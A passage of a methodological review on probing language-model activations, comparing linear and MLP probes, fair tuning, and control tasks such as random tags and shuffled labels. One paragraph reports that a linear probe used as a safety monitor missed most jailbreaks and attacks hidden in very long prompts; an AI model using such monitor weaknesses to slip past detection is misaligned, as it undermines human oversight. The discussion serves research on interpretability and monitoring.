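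Bhandari and colleagues also trained MLPs at the last token of the answer to predict correctness directly. These did better on TriviaQA than the probes with balanced labels in two of the three models, but worse in five of the six transfer tests. They take this as a sign that balancing removed shortcuts, but note that the two sets of probes read different tokens. Comparing LDA and MLPs on plain correctness labels, with training sets just as large, would help show how much of the MLP's lead depends on the exclusive-or.

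The amount of data may also explain the gap, since an MLP may need many examples before it can use a nonlinear pattern. The tests with 20,000 examples could have settled this, but the paper reports only LDA at that size. In the other study, the small samples may have hidden an advantage for MLPs. The high scores may have hidden one too, because a linear probe already reached 0.952, and another probe could improve on that by at most 0.048.

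It is also unclear whether Bhandari and colleagues found the best linear probe. They tried sixteen combinations of learning rate and batch size for the MLP, but ran logistic regression only with $C = 1$. On validation data, logistic regression trailed LDA by 0.03 to 0.04, which is surprising with so many examples, and they do not explain why. In the other study, well-regularised logistic regression beat shrinkage LDA by 0.032. If better-fitted logistic regression beat LDA by the same amount here, the MLPs would still lead by about 0.02, 0.04 and 0.07. A weak linear baseline might therefore account for much of the gap in Gemma-2-2b, but probably not for all of it in the other two models.

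Results for ready-made answers may not apply to answers that a model writes itself. Lee and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 817 examples. The difference-of-means direction from ready-made answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's own answers and a cosine similarity of −0.095 with the direction fitted to those answers. They therefore limit their claims to ready-made answers. Their evidence that the signal is linear is good for ready-made answers, but it doesn't establish what form the signal takes when a model writes its own.

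### Small samples and short training

In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, linear probes usually outperformed MLPs on a dataset of 565 examples, but MLPs always did better on one of 15,384. One possible explanation is that the MLPs overfit the smaller dataset. With five-fold cross-validation, each probe had to learn 23 classes from about 452 examples, which is at most 0.22 examples per input dimension.

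It is just as plausible that the MLP lost to logistic regression because it was trained too little. It ran for a fixed 20 passes through the data in batches of 64, which comes to about 160 weight updates on the small dataset and about 3,900 on the large one. Comparing scores on the training data would separate this explanation from overfitting, because an overfitted probe does very well on its training examples, unlike an undertrained one.

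The larger dataset also contains less independent data than its 15,384 examples suggest. They are the wrong options for 3,846 multiple-choice questions, and the four wrong options for each question share a label. In the condition where the model saw only the question, those four examples had identical activations. The MLP still did better in that condition, by 0.007 to 0.029, so 3,846 distinct examples were apparently enough for it.

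Sample size may not have caused the reversal, because the two datasets also involve different tasks. On the small dataset, the probes identify the misconception behind a wrong answer. On the large one, they identify the mathematical concept a question requires, which may suit an MLP better. The gaps on the small dataset were also much smaller than the variation in the linear probe's score between folds (a standard deviation of up to 0.09). Fitting both probes to random subsets of 565 examples from the large dataset would test the effect of size alone.

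### A linear probe with the wrong settings

Kramár and colleagues tested their linear probe on twelve public classification tasks, using activations from Gemma-2 9B, and it had a median AUROC of 0.814. Logistic regression, another way to fit a linear probe, had a median of 0.944 in results they took from an earlier study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

They attribute the difference to their training settings, which they had tuned for attention probes with at least ten times as many parameters. They normally trained probes for 1,000 steps with the AdamW optimiser at a learning rate of 0.0001. An AdamW step usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate, so a weight could move by only about 0.1 over the whole run. That may be too little for a linear probe, which has no further layers to amplify small changes.

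The linear probe's scores suffered more on some datasets than on others. On three sets of news topics it scored 0.97, about as well as logistic regression. On a dataset about virtue ethics it scored 0.67, while logistic regression scored 0.99. A researcher who saw only the linear probe's scores could have concluded that news topics are linearly readable and virtues are not.

The choice of baseline also changes how much the more complex probes seem to add. The attention probe had a median of 0.975, which is 0.161 above the badly fitted linear probe but only 0.031 above logistic regression. Kramár and colleagues rightly use logistic regression as the reference in their charts. But they also conclude that probe design matters about ten times as much as random seed on these tasks, and that figure still relies on the badly fitted probe.

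The same problem may affect the linear baselines in the paper's main experiment, where the linear probe had a weighted error of 6.18% and the best attention-based design for long prompts had 2.50%. Fitting probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the linear probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, and a probe that averages over all tokens would probably miss most of those however well it was fitted. But the linear probe also missed 70% of known jailbreaks, compared with 4% for the attention-based design, and better fitting might have narrowed that difference.

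### How to fit rival probes fairly

Each probe family needs its own tuning. For logistic regression, the activations should be rescaled and values of $C$ tried across several powers of ten, with a wider range if the best value lies at the edge. LDA needs $\alpha$ tuned, and an MLP needs tuning of at least the learning rate, the number of hidden units and the length of training. Because logistic regression has a convex loss, researchers can check whether training has finished by seeing whether a longer run or a different optimiser reaches the same loss.

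Each kind of probe should have the same search budget, counted as the number of configurations tried. Every extra configuration is another chance to get a high validation score by luck, so a researcher who tries 48 MLPs and one linear probe favours the MLP. Trying different layers and random seeds counts towards the budget too. Only the probe of each kind with the best validation score should be evaluated on the test data, which must not be used for tuning.

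Comparing probes at a single training size can mislead, so it helps to plot a learning curve, which shows each probe's test score against the number of training examples. The penalty needs to be retuned at every size because the best value changes with the amount of data. Examples that come from the same question should stay together in the subsets. Lee and colleagues found that a linear probe restricted to three dimensions did better than full logistic regression with 200 examples or fewer, but full logistic regression did better with 500 or more.

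Training each probe with several seeds shows how much of a gap is due to chance. Kramár and colleagues trained every design 100 times, and on the public tasks the best seed's AUROC was 0.007 to 0.014 above the median, depending on the design. A fair comparison uses the median for both families or the best of 100 for both. Refitting on different samples of the training data also matters, especially for linear probes, which may barely change with the seed. If the MLP still leads by more than the variation between refits, and the lead has stopped shrinking as the training set grows, poor fitting is unlikely to explain it.

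## How control tasks show what a probe can memorise

An MLP probe can also outscore a linear probe because it has learned part of the task from its own training labels. Hewitt illustrates this with an invented language in the blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019). Its words belong to three parts of speech, Q, R and S, but the network's activations separate them into only two groups, one of which mixes R words with S words. A probe that could read only the group would confuse R with S, and the researcher would notice. But real activations usually also reveal which word the network is reading, so a flexible probe can learn from its labels which words are R and which are S, and score well on a distinction the network doesn't make.

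In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise in this way. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model that places two recurrent layers on top of a fixed vector for each word. ELMo is long obsolete, but control tasks are still used. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) applied them to 19 training checkpoints of two Pythia models.

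### A random tag for every word

The real task is to label each word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun, plural noun or adjective. The control task uses the same sentences, activations and set of tags, and changes only which tag each word gets.

Hewitt and Liang assigned one random tag to each distinct word (word type) in the corpus, drawing tags in proportion to their frequency in the real labels. Every occurrence of the word then received that tag. If "run" is assigned "adjective", for example, it counts as an adjective in both "they run" and "a long run", although it is a verb in the first and a noun in the second. They trained a new probe on these labels, with the same design and settings as the probe for the real task, and scored it on held-out sentences.

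Nothing in ELMo could reflect the random tags. Each word's tag is also drawn independently, so the tag for "cat" doesn't help predict the tag for "dog", however similar the two words' activations are. No general rule about language would help either, so to get a word right, the probe has to identify it from its activations and have memorised its tag in training.

For a word that never occurred in training, the probe can only guess. The highest possible score is therefore the share of held-out words that also occur in the training set, plus correct guesses on the new ones. If 3% of held-out words are new and the most common tag covers 13% of the text, the ceiling is $0.97 + 0.03 \times 0.13$, or about 97.4%. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a lookup table reaches this ceiling without learning any weights.

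In some of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a probe had to predict how frequent a word or short sequence of words was. It could not reuse what it had memorised, because no word or sequence appeared in both the training set and the test set. The control probes did worse than if they had predicted the average value every time. The probes for the real frequencies could still succeed, because frequency follows patterns that carry over to new words.

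A probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. A selective probe predicts the real labels well and the random ones badly.

### Random rules for grammatical parents

Hewitt and Liang also tested probes that find each word's grammatical parent. In "The cat chased a mouse", the parent of "The" is "cat" and the parent of "cat" is "chased". The probe scores every word in the sentence as a possible parent and picks the one with the highest score, so its answer is a position in the sentence. The control task could not assign each word type a fixed random position, because a word assigned position 9 would have no valid answer in a five-word sentence.

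Each word type is instead randomly assigned one of three rules, with equal probability. Its parent is always the word itself, always the first word of the sentence, or always the last word. If "cat" is assigned the last-word rule, its parent in the example is "mouse", and in any other sentence it is whatever word comes last. These links do not form a proper grammatical tree, but this does not matter because each word's parent is scored separately.

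The probe again has to recognise each word and recall the rule randomly assigned to it, and it also has to recognise the first and last words of a sentence. But it has less to memorise, because there are three possible rules instead of 45 tags. A probe that applied the same rule to every word would be right about a third of the time. A selectivity of 10 points on this task therefore doesn't mean the same as 10 points on tagging.

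### The results on ELMo

The probes read the activations of ELMo's first layer, which has 1,024 numbers for each word. The training set had 39,832 sentences and about 950,000 words. By default, the MLP probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. The table gives the results for tagging. Dropout here sets a random 40% of a probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step. For the tuned probes, Hewitt and Liang hand-picked settings that gave both high accuracy and high selectivity.

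| Settings | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Default | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Default | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dropout | Linear | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Dropout | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Dropout | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Tuned | Linear | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
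| Tuned | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Tuned | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

With default settings, the linear probe and the one-layer MLP differ by only 0.1 points on the real tags, which could easily be noise. When Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, retrained the two-layer MLP on the same data with a different random seed, its accuracy changed from 97.48% to 97.38%. On the random tags, however, the one-layer MLP is more than 20 points ahead of the linear probe.

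The linear probe's 71% is also high for a task that only memorising can solve. With 1,024 numbers per word, the probe can assign arbitrary tags to about a thousand words using one weighted sum per tag, as long as all the activations for a given word are close together. A small number of common words, such as "the" and "of", make up much of any English text, so a probe can tag most of the corpus correctly without learning the rare words. The one-layer MLP has about 1.07 million weights, compared with 46,000 for the linear probe, and can memorise many more words.

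For grammatical parents, the simplest probe was the bilinear one.

| Settings | Probe | Real parents | Random rules | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Default | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Default | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Dropout | Bilinear | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Dropout | MLP, one hidden layer | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
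| Dropout | MLP, two hidden layers | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| Tuned | Bilinear | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Tuned | MLP, one hidden layer | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Tuned | MLP, two hidden layers | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

Here the MLPs are clearly more accurate than the bilinear probe, and again less selective. The paper's text gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, which would make the difference in selectivity much larger, but its results table lists that figure for the bilinear probe with dropout. The default probe's selectivity was 6.6.

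Negative selectivity, like the one-layer MLP's −0.7, means only that the random labels were easier to predict than the real ones. Wang and colleagues found negative values at every checkpoint when linear probes predicted how far a word was from its parent and how deep it was in the grammatical tree. They explain that these properties depend mostly on context, whereas a linear probe can easily identify the word itself and recall the random label assigned to it. Selectivity still rose steadily as the language models trained, so the activations were becoming more informative about both properties.

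### What made probes more selective

Hewitt and Liang tried five ways of restricting the probes. The most straightforward was to shrink the MLPs' hidden layers. Using 10 hidden units for tagging and 50 for predicting grammatical parents raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy, and they concluded that MLP probes with hundreds of hidden units are larger than necessary.

How well a probe memorises random tags depends on more than its number of weights. The paper gives the hidden size of the tuned MLP taggers as 10 in one place and 45 in another. If it was 10, the tuned one-layer MLP had the same number of weights as the tuned linear probe, whose weight matrix the researchers had limited to rank 10. Both would multiply the activations by a matrix with 10 rows and then by one with 45 rows, for a total of 10,690 weights, and only the MLP would apply a ReLU in between. Yet the MLP's accuracy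 on the random tags was 80.6%, compared with 64.0% for the linear probe.

Weight decay, a form of L2 regularisation, also worked, especially for grammatical parents. But it worked only at certain strengths, which the researchers had to find by trial and error.

Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of 39,832 made the taggers more selective, but it also made the probes for grammatical parents much less accurate. The idea is that a probe can learn a general rule from a few examples but has to see each word to memorise it. Some of the gain in selectivity is automatic, because with fewer training sentences more of the held-out words are new, which lowers the highest possible control score. Selectivity can therefore rise even if the probe remembers the words it has seen just as well as before.

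Stopping training early had little effect on selectivity in tagging, even when training stopped after 1,500 updates, less than one pass through the data. It did make the MLPs that predict grammatical parents more selective.

Dropout was the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, but it did not reliably help the MLPs. It slightly lowered the selectivity of both MLP taggers. For grammatical parents, it raised the selectivity of the one-layer MLP from −0.7 to 0.7 and lowered that of the two-layer MLP from 1.9 to 1.3. Dropout did help the simpler probes, and it more than doubled the bilinear probe's selectivity. The bilinear probe's selectivity was 16.7 with dropout and 7.9 with the paper's tuned settings, and dropout made it only 0.6 points less accurate than the tuned version, so the paper's claim that its tuned settings always beat dropout on selectivity is wrong for this probe.

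Regularisation usually aims to stop a model from learning patterns that hold only in its training data. Memorised tags also hold in the held-out sentences, because most words in those sentences occur in the training set with the same random tags. A method that improves performance on new sentences can therefore also improve the control score. With dropout, the one-layer MLP's accuracy on the random tags rose from 92.8% to 93.4%.

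### Whether control tasks shrink the discrepancy

Running a control task does not change the probes for the real task, so it can bring their answers closer together only if researchers use selectivity to choose the probes' settings.

The default probes had nearly the same tagging accuracy, but the control task revealed a 21.5-point gap in their selectivity. Tuning narrowed the gap to 16.4 points. Hewitt and Liang conclude that linear and bilinear probes are the most selective even after tuning, and that they are fairly selective without it.

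For grammatical parents, tuning removed the one-layer MLP's clear advantage in accuracy. The MLP was 3.3 points ahead of the bilinear probe with default settings, but 0.5 points behind after tuning. The 0.5-point difference is too small to mean much, because what appears to be the same default bilinear probe scored 89.0% in the paper's main experiment and 89.7% in its comparison of layers.

About half of this change came from the bilinear probe, whose accuracy rose from 89.0% to 91.0% with a small amount of weight decay. This suggests that the default probe was poorly regularised. The other half came from the MLP, whose accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.5% under stronger weight decay. The scores do not show whether the MLP lost accuracy because it could no longer memorise as many words or because it could no longer compute a nonlinear function that the real task requires.

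The two-layer MLP stayed 1.8 points ahead of the bilinear probe after tuning. If we pick the most accurate version of each probe from the table, ignoring selectivity, its lead is 3.7 points (94.7% against 91.0%). Hewitt and Liang take the MLPs' lead as a sign that some of ELMo's information about grammatical structure is not available to a bilinear function, and say that an MLP may be the better choice in such cases. Control tasks therefore removed the discrepancy for only one pair of probes, at one choice of settings.

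The difference in selectivity has also appeared in newer models. Linear probes were usually more selective than MLP probes in the 25 models that Li and Subramani studied. Halfway through Llama-3-8B, the two probes for inflection were almost equally accurate, but the linear probe had a selectivity of 48 points and the MLP probe 41. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, the MLP probe was about 6 points more selective at the same depth.

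An MLP can also look selective because it is badly fitted. At the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the MLP's selectivity for inflection was 58 points and the linear probe's was 55, but the MLP was 7 points less accurate on the real labels. Its selectivity was higher only because it trailed the linear probe by even more on the random labels. Selectivity should therefore never be the only criterion for choosing a probe.

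### The ranking of the layers

Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the first layer's advantage came more from identifying words than from encoding parts of speech. The first layer is closer to the input, so words may be easier to identify there, and knowing a word helps a great deal in predicting its part of speech. They compared the two layers with an untrained network that had the same recurrent design and took ELMo's own word vectors as input. The table shows the tagging results.

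| Activations | Linear, accuracy | Linear, selectivity | MLP, accuracy | MLP, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| First layer of ELMo | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| Second layer of ELMo | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The first layer has higher accuracy under both probes, but the second has higher selectivity, by 5.4 points under the linear probe. Hewitt and Liang report the same reversal for grammatical parents, but only for the MLP. The bilinear probe's selectivity was higher on the first layer (6.7) than on the second (6.2).

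The linear probe's accuracy on the random tags fell from 71.2% on the first layer to about 65.2% on the second, because words were harder to identify from the second layer. This drop raised selectivity by 6 points, while slightly lower accuracy on the real tags reduced it by 0.6. A layer can therefore score well on selectivity simply by losing information about words, so the reversal doesn't mean that the second layer encodes parts of speech better. The blog post says that the result "merely reopens the question" of which layer is better.

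Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) later answered that question more directly in *Conditional probing*. They gave one linear probe only the word's fixed input vector and another both that vector and a layer's activations. The second probe's improvement over the first measures what the layer adds to knowing the word. For coarse parts of speech, simply subtracting the score of a probe on the word vectors from the score of a probe on each layer gave 0.20 bits for ELMo's first layer and 0.16 for the second. With conditional probing, the layers reduced uncertainty about the tag by 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so the first layer's lead was half as large. Easy access to the word explained part of that lead, as the selectivity results had suggested, but the first layer stayed ahead.

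Selectivity is more informative in the comparison with the untrained network. The MLP's accuracy on the real tags was almost the same for ELMo's second layer (97.0%) as for that network (97.1%). But the MLP was worse at identifying words from the second layer, scoring 88.2% on the random tags compared with 95.5% for the untrained network. To do as well on the real tags, it must have used other information in the second layer, presumably something ELMo had learned from context. Pimentel and colleagues instead conclude from the similar accuracies on the real tags that the MLP was not powerful enough to extract everything the second layer contains.

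### Different errors at the same accuracy

Two taggers with accuracies of 97.2% and 97.3% could disagree on anywhere from 0.1% to 5.5% of words. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten one-layer MLPs and examined which tags each kind confused, but they did not measure how often the probes disagreed.

The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", where the corpus labels "rental" as an adjective. The linear probes tended to label such words as nouns, but they were better at recognising singular proper nouns. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co." and "Cara Operations Co.", the MLPs often labelled the word ending in "-s" as a plural proper noun, while the corpus labels it as singular.

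Hewitt and Liang suggest, but did not test, that the MLP detects signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and then combines them, which a linear probe is less able to do. If so, the MLP would be constructing the category itself. However, the difference between linear and MLP probes may have another explanation. If plurality and being a proper noun each had a direction in the activations, the four kinds of noun would lie at the corners of a square, and a linear probe with a separate score for each tag could pick out every corner.

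Errors such as labelling "Systems" plural because of its ending also look more like a general rule applied in the wrong place than like memorisation. A probe that had memorised the word would give it the tag it most often had in training. Pimentel and colleagues object that the MLP makes fewer errors overall, so a few examples of this kind are a poor reason to trust the linear probe more.

### Being able to memorise and actually memorising

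A control task involves training a second probe on different labels. If an MLP gets 92.8% of random tags right, then a probe of the same kind, trained the same way on the same activations, can memorise the tags of most words. The MLP trained on the real tags could have memorised just as much, but it has different weights, so the control score does not show that it did.

A probe can reduce its training loss on the random tags only by memorising. On the real tags, it can also use patterns that many words share, which are often easier to learn. The results on ELMo suggest that the MLP didn't rely heavily on its extra capacity to memorise. Tuning lowered the one-layer MLP's accuracy by 12.2 points on the random tags but by only 0.1 on the real tags. Across all nine taggers, accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 94.1% on the random tags and from 97.0% to 97.5% on the real tags.

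Voita and Titov trained a two-layer MLP probe with a method that removes unnecessary units. For the real tags, the probe kept 55 units in its first hidden layer and 35 in its second, and was 97.7% accurate. For the random tags, it kept 272 and 260 units and was 92.2% accurate. The real task evidently has a much more compact solution, but an ordinary MLP is not trained to be compact and might still have learned a different solution.

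Knowing the word still matters. When Voita and Titov gave the MLP only ELMo's fixed word vectors, which carry no information about the context, it was 93.7% accurate on the real tags. Most of a tagger's score could therefore come from learning which tag usually goes with which word. A linear tagger could also learn much of this, because it can memorise the common words. The same MLP reached 97.5% on ELMo's first layer, and only that gain of about four points clearly depends on context.

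Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, trained probes on random tags for GPT-2 and for a copy of GPT-2 with all its weights reset to random values. An MLP's control accuracy was 69.6% on GPT-2 and 45.7% on the reset copy, and logistic regression's was 48.8% and 35.8%. Words were harder to identify from the reset network's activations, so their tags were harder to recall. The untrained network in the ELMo experiments kept ELMo's trained word vectors, which may be why its control accuracy was higher than ELMo's.

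The same study found that a control task and a reset network can rank methods differently by how much of the task they learn by themselves. The study's third method had no separate probe and instead trained a sequence of input vectors that prompted GPT-2 to name the tag. This method was 74.5% accurate on the random tags and had the lowest selectivity of the three, which would make it the one that memorises most. But on the reset network, it learned least. It got only 13.1% of the real tags right, barely more than the 12.6% it would have scored by always choosing the most common tag, while the MLP got 47.9% and logistic regression 38.8%.

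Equal scores on the real and control tasks are easy to over-interpret. *Steerable but Not Decodable* treats a control score that matches or exceeds the real one as a sign that a probe has found nothing. In its test on the colours of objects, an MLP probe on one Llama model had the right colour among its top ten answers 82.4% of the time, and the control task's random colour 88.2% of the time. These scores are a good reason not to claim that the probe found the colours, but they do not show that the activations lack the information. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe could score well on any assignment by listing colour words among its top ten answers.

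High selectivity is evidence that a probe's success on the real task does not come from memorising a separate label for every word. Barez and colleagues go further and write that it indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but it is weaker evidence for that. For example, a probe that recognised plural nouns only by a final "-s" could be highly selective, because word endings do not help it predict random tags.

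## Choosing a control that fits the data

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks work only because words repeat. A probe can memorise a word's random tag in training and reuse it when the same word occurs in the held-out sentences. But many probes now take as input one vector for a whole prompt, question or answer, and most of these texts occur only once. Barez and colleagues describe a control task simply as one that assigns random labels to inputs. A control built that way cannot measure memorisation if the inputs don't repeat.

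### Why every probe scores at chance

Suppose a researcher gives each of several thousand prompts a random label, trains a probe on most of them and tests it on the rest. The labels of the test prompts have no connection with their activations or with anything in the training set. If the probe predicts class $k$ for a share $q_k$ of the test prompts, and a share $p_k$ of the labels belong to that class, its expected accuracy is

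$$\sum_k q_k\, p_k.$$

With $K$ equally common classes, every $p_k$ is $1/K$, so the sum is $1/K$ whatever the probe predicts. Even if an MLP has memorised every training label, those labels don't help it predict the random label of a new prompt. The control score can rise above chance only if the items given random labels, such as words or questions, occur in both the training and the test data.

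*Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of vision-language models, applied the 2019 recipe to multiple-choice questions about images. The researchers gave each question a random letter from A to D and retrained their linear probes on these labels with five-fold cross-validation. The paper treats any above-chance score as a sign of the probe's capacity. But cross-validation scores each probe on questions it wasn't trained on, so the expected score is 25% at any capacity. Selectivity is then accuracy minus 25 points. A probe with 66% accuracy would have a selectivity of about 41 points, whether it was linear or a large MLP.

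A 25% baseline is a little low here because the four letters aren't equally common among the real answers. The answers have an entropy of 1.267 nats, compared with 1.386 for equally common letters, so always choosing the most common letter would score above 25%. Shuffling the real labels instead of drawing new ones avoids this problem because it preserves how often each label occurs.

### What shuffled labels can rule out

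Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, studied language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. For each of 2,391 questions, they wrote three prompts containing five documents each. In one prompt a document contained the answer, in another none did, and in the third two documents gave contradictory answers. Logistic-regression probes on the last token told the three cases apart with an accuracy of 0.69 to 0.91, depending on the language model. The researchers kept all three prompts for a question on the same side of the train-test split.

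Shuffling the labels lowered accuracy to 0.332 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.013. The control probes performed at chance, as any probe would have with shuffled labels. With 1,435 test prompts and three equally common classes, random guessing would give an average of 0.333 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23/1435} \approx 0.012$.

Huq and colleagues infer that their probes were not "simply separating arbitrary classes". The shuffled-label control cannot support this, because a probe that separated arbitrary classes perfectly in training would also have scored 0.33 on the test prompts. The control is still worth running to catch errors in the experiment. A score well above 0.33 could have meant that the code scored probes on their own training examples, or that the researchers had used the test data to pick the best of dozens of layers. The control would miss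 some leaks, such as a prompt that appeared twice in the dataset, because each copy would have received its own shuffled label.

The shuffled-label control doesn't help explain disagreements between probes either. On validation data for the language model OLMo-2-1B, an MLP probe scored 0.83 and the linear probe 0.73. Both would score about 0.33 with shuffled labels, so subtracting the control score would leave the ten-point gap unchanged. It is more informative to let a linear probe read the three best layers instead of one. That probe scored 0.80, so a weighted sum of more activations could achieve most of the MLP's gain.

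### Matching the control to the explanation

A useful control removes the property under study but keeps the other factor that might explain the probe's score. If the probe still does well, that factor may be enough to explain the original score. The table shows which explanation each alternative control can test.

| Control | What stays the same | Explanation under test |
|---|---|---|
| One random label for each repeated unit | activations, and the units that training and test data share | the probe recognises the unit and recalls its label |
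| Labels shuffled within groups | how common each label is in each group | the probe recognises the group and predicts its usual label |
| No shared words between training and test data | network, probe and real labels | the probe recalls labels of individual words |
| Untrained network | text, labels, probe and network design | the probe learns the task from whatever a random network passes on |
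| Same probe on the input text | text, labels and kind of probe | the words give the answer without the network |

The repeated unit can be something other than a word, such as a question. If a dataset contains ten paraphrases of each question, a researcher can give all ten the same random label and put some of them in the test set. A high control score would then show that the probe can recognise a question and recall its label.

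*Refit the Probe* (2026) used sequences in which the correct label can change at every step, as when the task is to say whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. For the control, each sequence received the complete series of labels from another sequence. This preserved how often each label occurs at each position and how labels follow one another, but broke their connection with the symbols in the sequence. Position alone allows accuracies of 0.500, 0.242 and 0.177 on the three tasks, and control accuracy stayed within 0.003 of these values. The real probes scored at least 0.938, so they were not just predicting the usual label for each position.

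### Positions in a chain of thought

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* had a similar problem with position. The researchers had two language models reason in writing about questions from 25 tasks. They then copied the activations at one token of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the token a success if the model answered correctly, and trained a linear probe to predict this label from the token's activations.

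Copying worked more often for tokens early in the reasoning than for later ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a token's position. Keeping all the tokens for a question in one fold does not prevent this, because tokens from different questions share the same positions. For example, nearly every chain of reasoning has a fiftieth token.

The researchers used two controls. The origin control applies the 2019 recipe to positions instead of words, giving all tokens at the same position one fixed random label. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the tokens at each position. This preserves the success rate at each position but randomizes which questions succeed there. The table gives the average AUROC over the 25 tasks.

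| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the probes could recognise positions to some extent. The within-position control shows that the success rates of those positions usually did little to help the probes predict the labels. There were exceptions such as multistep arithmetic, where LLaMA's within-position control reached 0.699, so position could account for much of the real probe's 0.879. On Boolean expressions, the control scored 0.508, close to guessing. All these control scores may be slightly low because the control probes used the regularisation penalty chosen for the real labels instead of one tuned for their own.

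Neither control accounts for differences between questions. Copying may succeed for almost any token when a question is easy and for almost none when it is hard. A probe that detected easy questions would beat both controls, even if it could not distinguish useful tokens from useless ones within a chain of reasoning. The researchers could test for this by shuffling the labels among the tokens of each question, or by computing the AUROC separately within each chain.

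They also trained probes on one task and tested them on the other 24. For LLaMA, the average AUROC was 0.663, and the within-position control fell to 0.518. They did not use the origin control here. Its random labels for positions in one task are unrelated to those in another, so every probe would have scored at chance.

### When training and test data share no words

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on language models' activations to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word. The probes could recover the count, although the models did little better than guessing when asked for it. It therefore matters whether the models had encoded the count or the probes had learned it from their training labels.

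No word appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and Datta and colleagues argue that this made control tasks unnecessary. They are right about the original kind of control task, which gives each word a random label. With no words shared between the sets, every probe would score at chance on it. Memorising the counts for the training words would not help a probe on the real test either.

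But they also say that their results "reflect genuine representation content rather than superficial memorization", and separate word lists aren't enough to show that, because different words can share parts. "Kindness" and "sadness" may both end in the token "ness", and the word-level probes read the activations at the last token, so a probe could learn that this token usually means at least two s's. "Distribute" and "distributed" could be on opposite sides of the split, with similar activations and the same number of i's. Longer words also tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe that detected only length would do better than guessing.

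One of their experiments does exclude shared endings. The task is to count how often the given letter occurs in a single token, and no token appears in more than one set. For whole words, the split could keep all forms of a word in the same set, and do the same for all words that end in the same token. A probe given only the word's length would show how much length contributes.

### A control as a pass mark

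*Steerable but Not Decodable* used a control to decide which results to accept. It studied function vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a language model's activations to make it perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. In 10 of 72 combinations of model and task, adding the vector worked, but the logit lens could not read the answer from any layer. The study counted an answer as readable if the right token was among the top ten for more than 10% of examples.

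For every combination, the researcher trained an MLP probe on the real answers and another on shuffled ones as a control. A result counted only if the real score was above 10% and at least 5 points above the control. Five of the ten cases met both conditions.

| Model and task | Logit lens | MLP probe | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (instruction-tuned), first letter of a word | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.57 |
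| Llama (instruction-tuned), first letter of a word | 0.047 | 0.493 | 0.18 |
| Llama, capital of a country | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.27 |
| Llama, category of a thing | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.26 |
| Mistral (instruction-tuned), capital of a country | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.11 |

The control measured how often ten guesses include the right answer by luck. It could not measure how well an MLP memorises inputs, because the test inputs were new to the probes. If all 26 letters were equally common as first letters, ten different guesses would include the right one 38% of the time, and the Gemma control scored 34.6%. The paper attributes high control scores to both the probe's capacity and the distribution of the labels, but only the label distribution can explain high scores on new inputs.

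On the object-colour task, where ten guesses can cover nearly every common colour, the MLP probes scored 0.82 to 0.88 on the six models and the controls scored 0.88 to 0.99. All six results therefore missed the pass mark, and the paper calls them false positives.

However, the information may be present even when a result is rejected. By the paper's main count, the logit lens could read object colours in at least two of the six models, the original Gemma and the instruction-tuned Llama. Perhaps the information was there and the control made it impossible to confirm. But the study did not apply the control to the logit lens, which may have passed only because the models ranked colour words highly for every object. Counting only the top answer would help settle this, because a probe could no longer succeed by listing several colours.

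The pass mark is also lenient for such small datasets. Each task had 60 to 95 examples, of which only 12 to 19 were used for testing, so a single example changed accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. The study also trained probes at about 18 layers per combination, so each combination had many chances to pass by luck. Gemma's selectivity of 0.57 is too large to explain by luck, but Mistral's 0.11 could be, since it amounts to about two countries in the test set.

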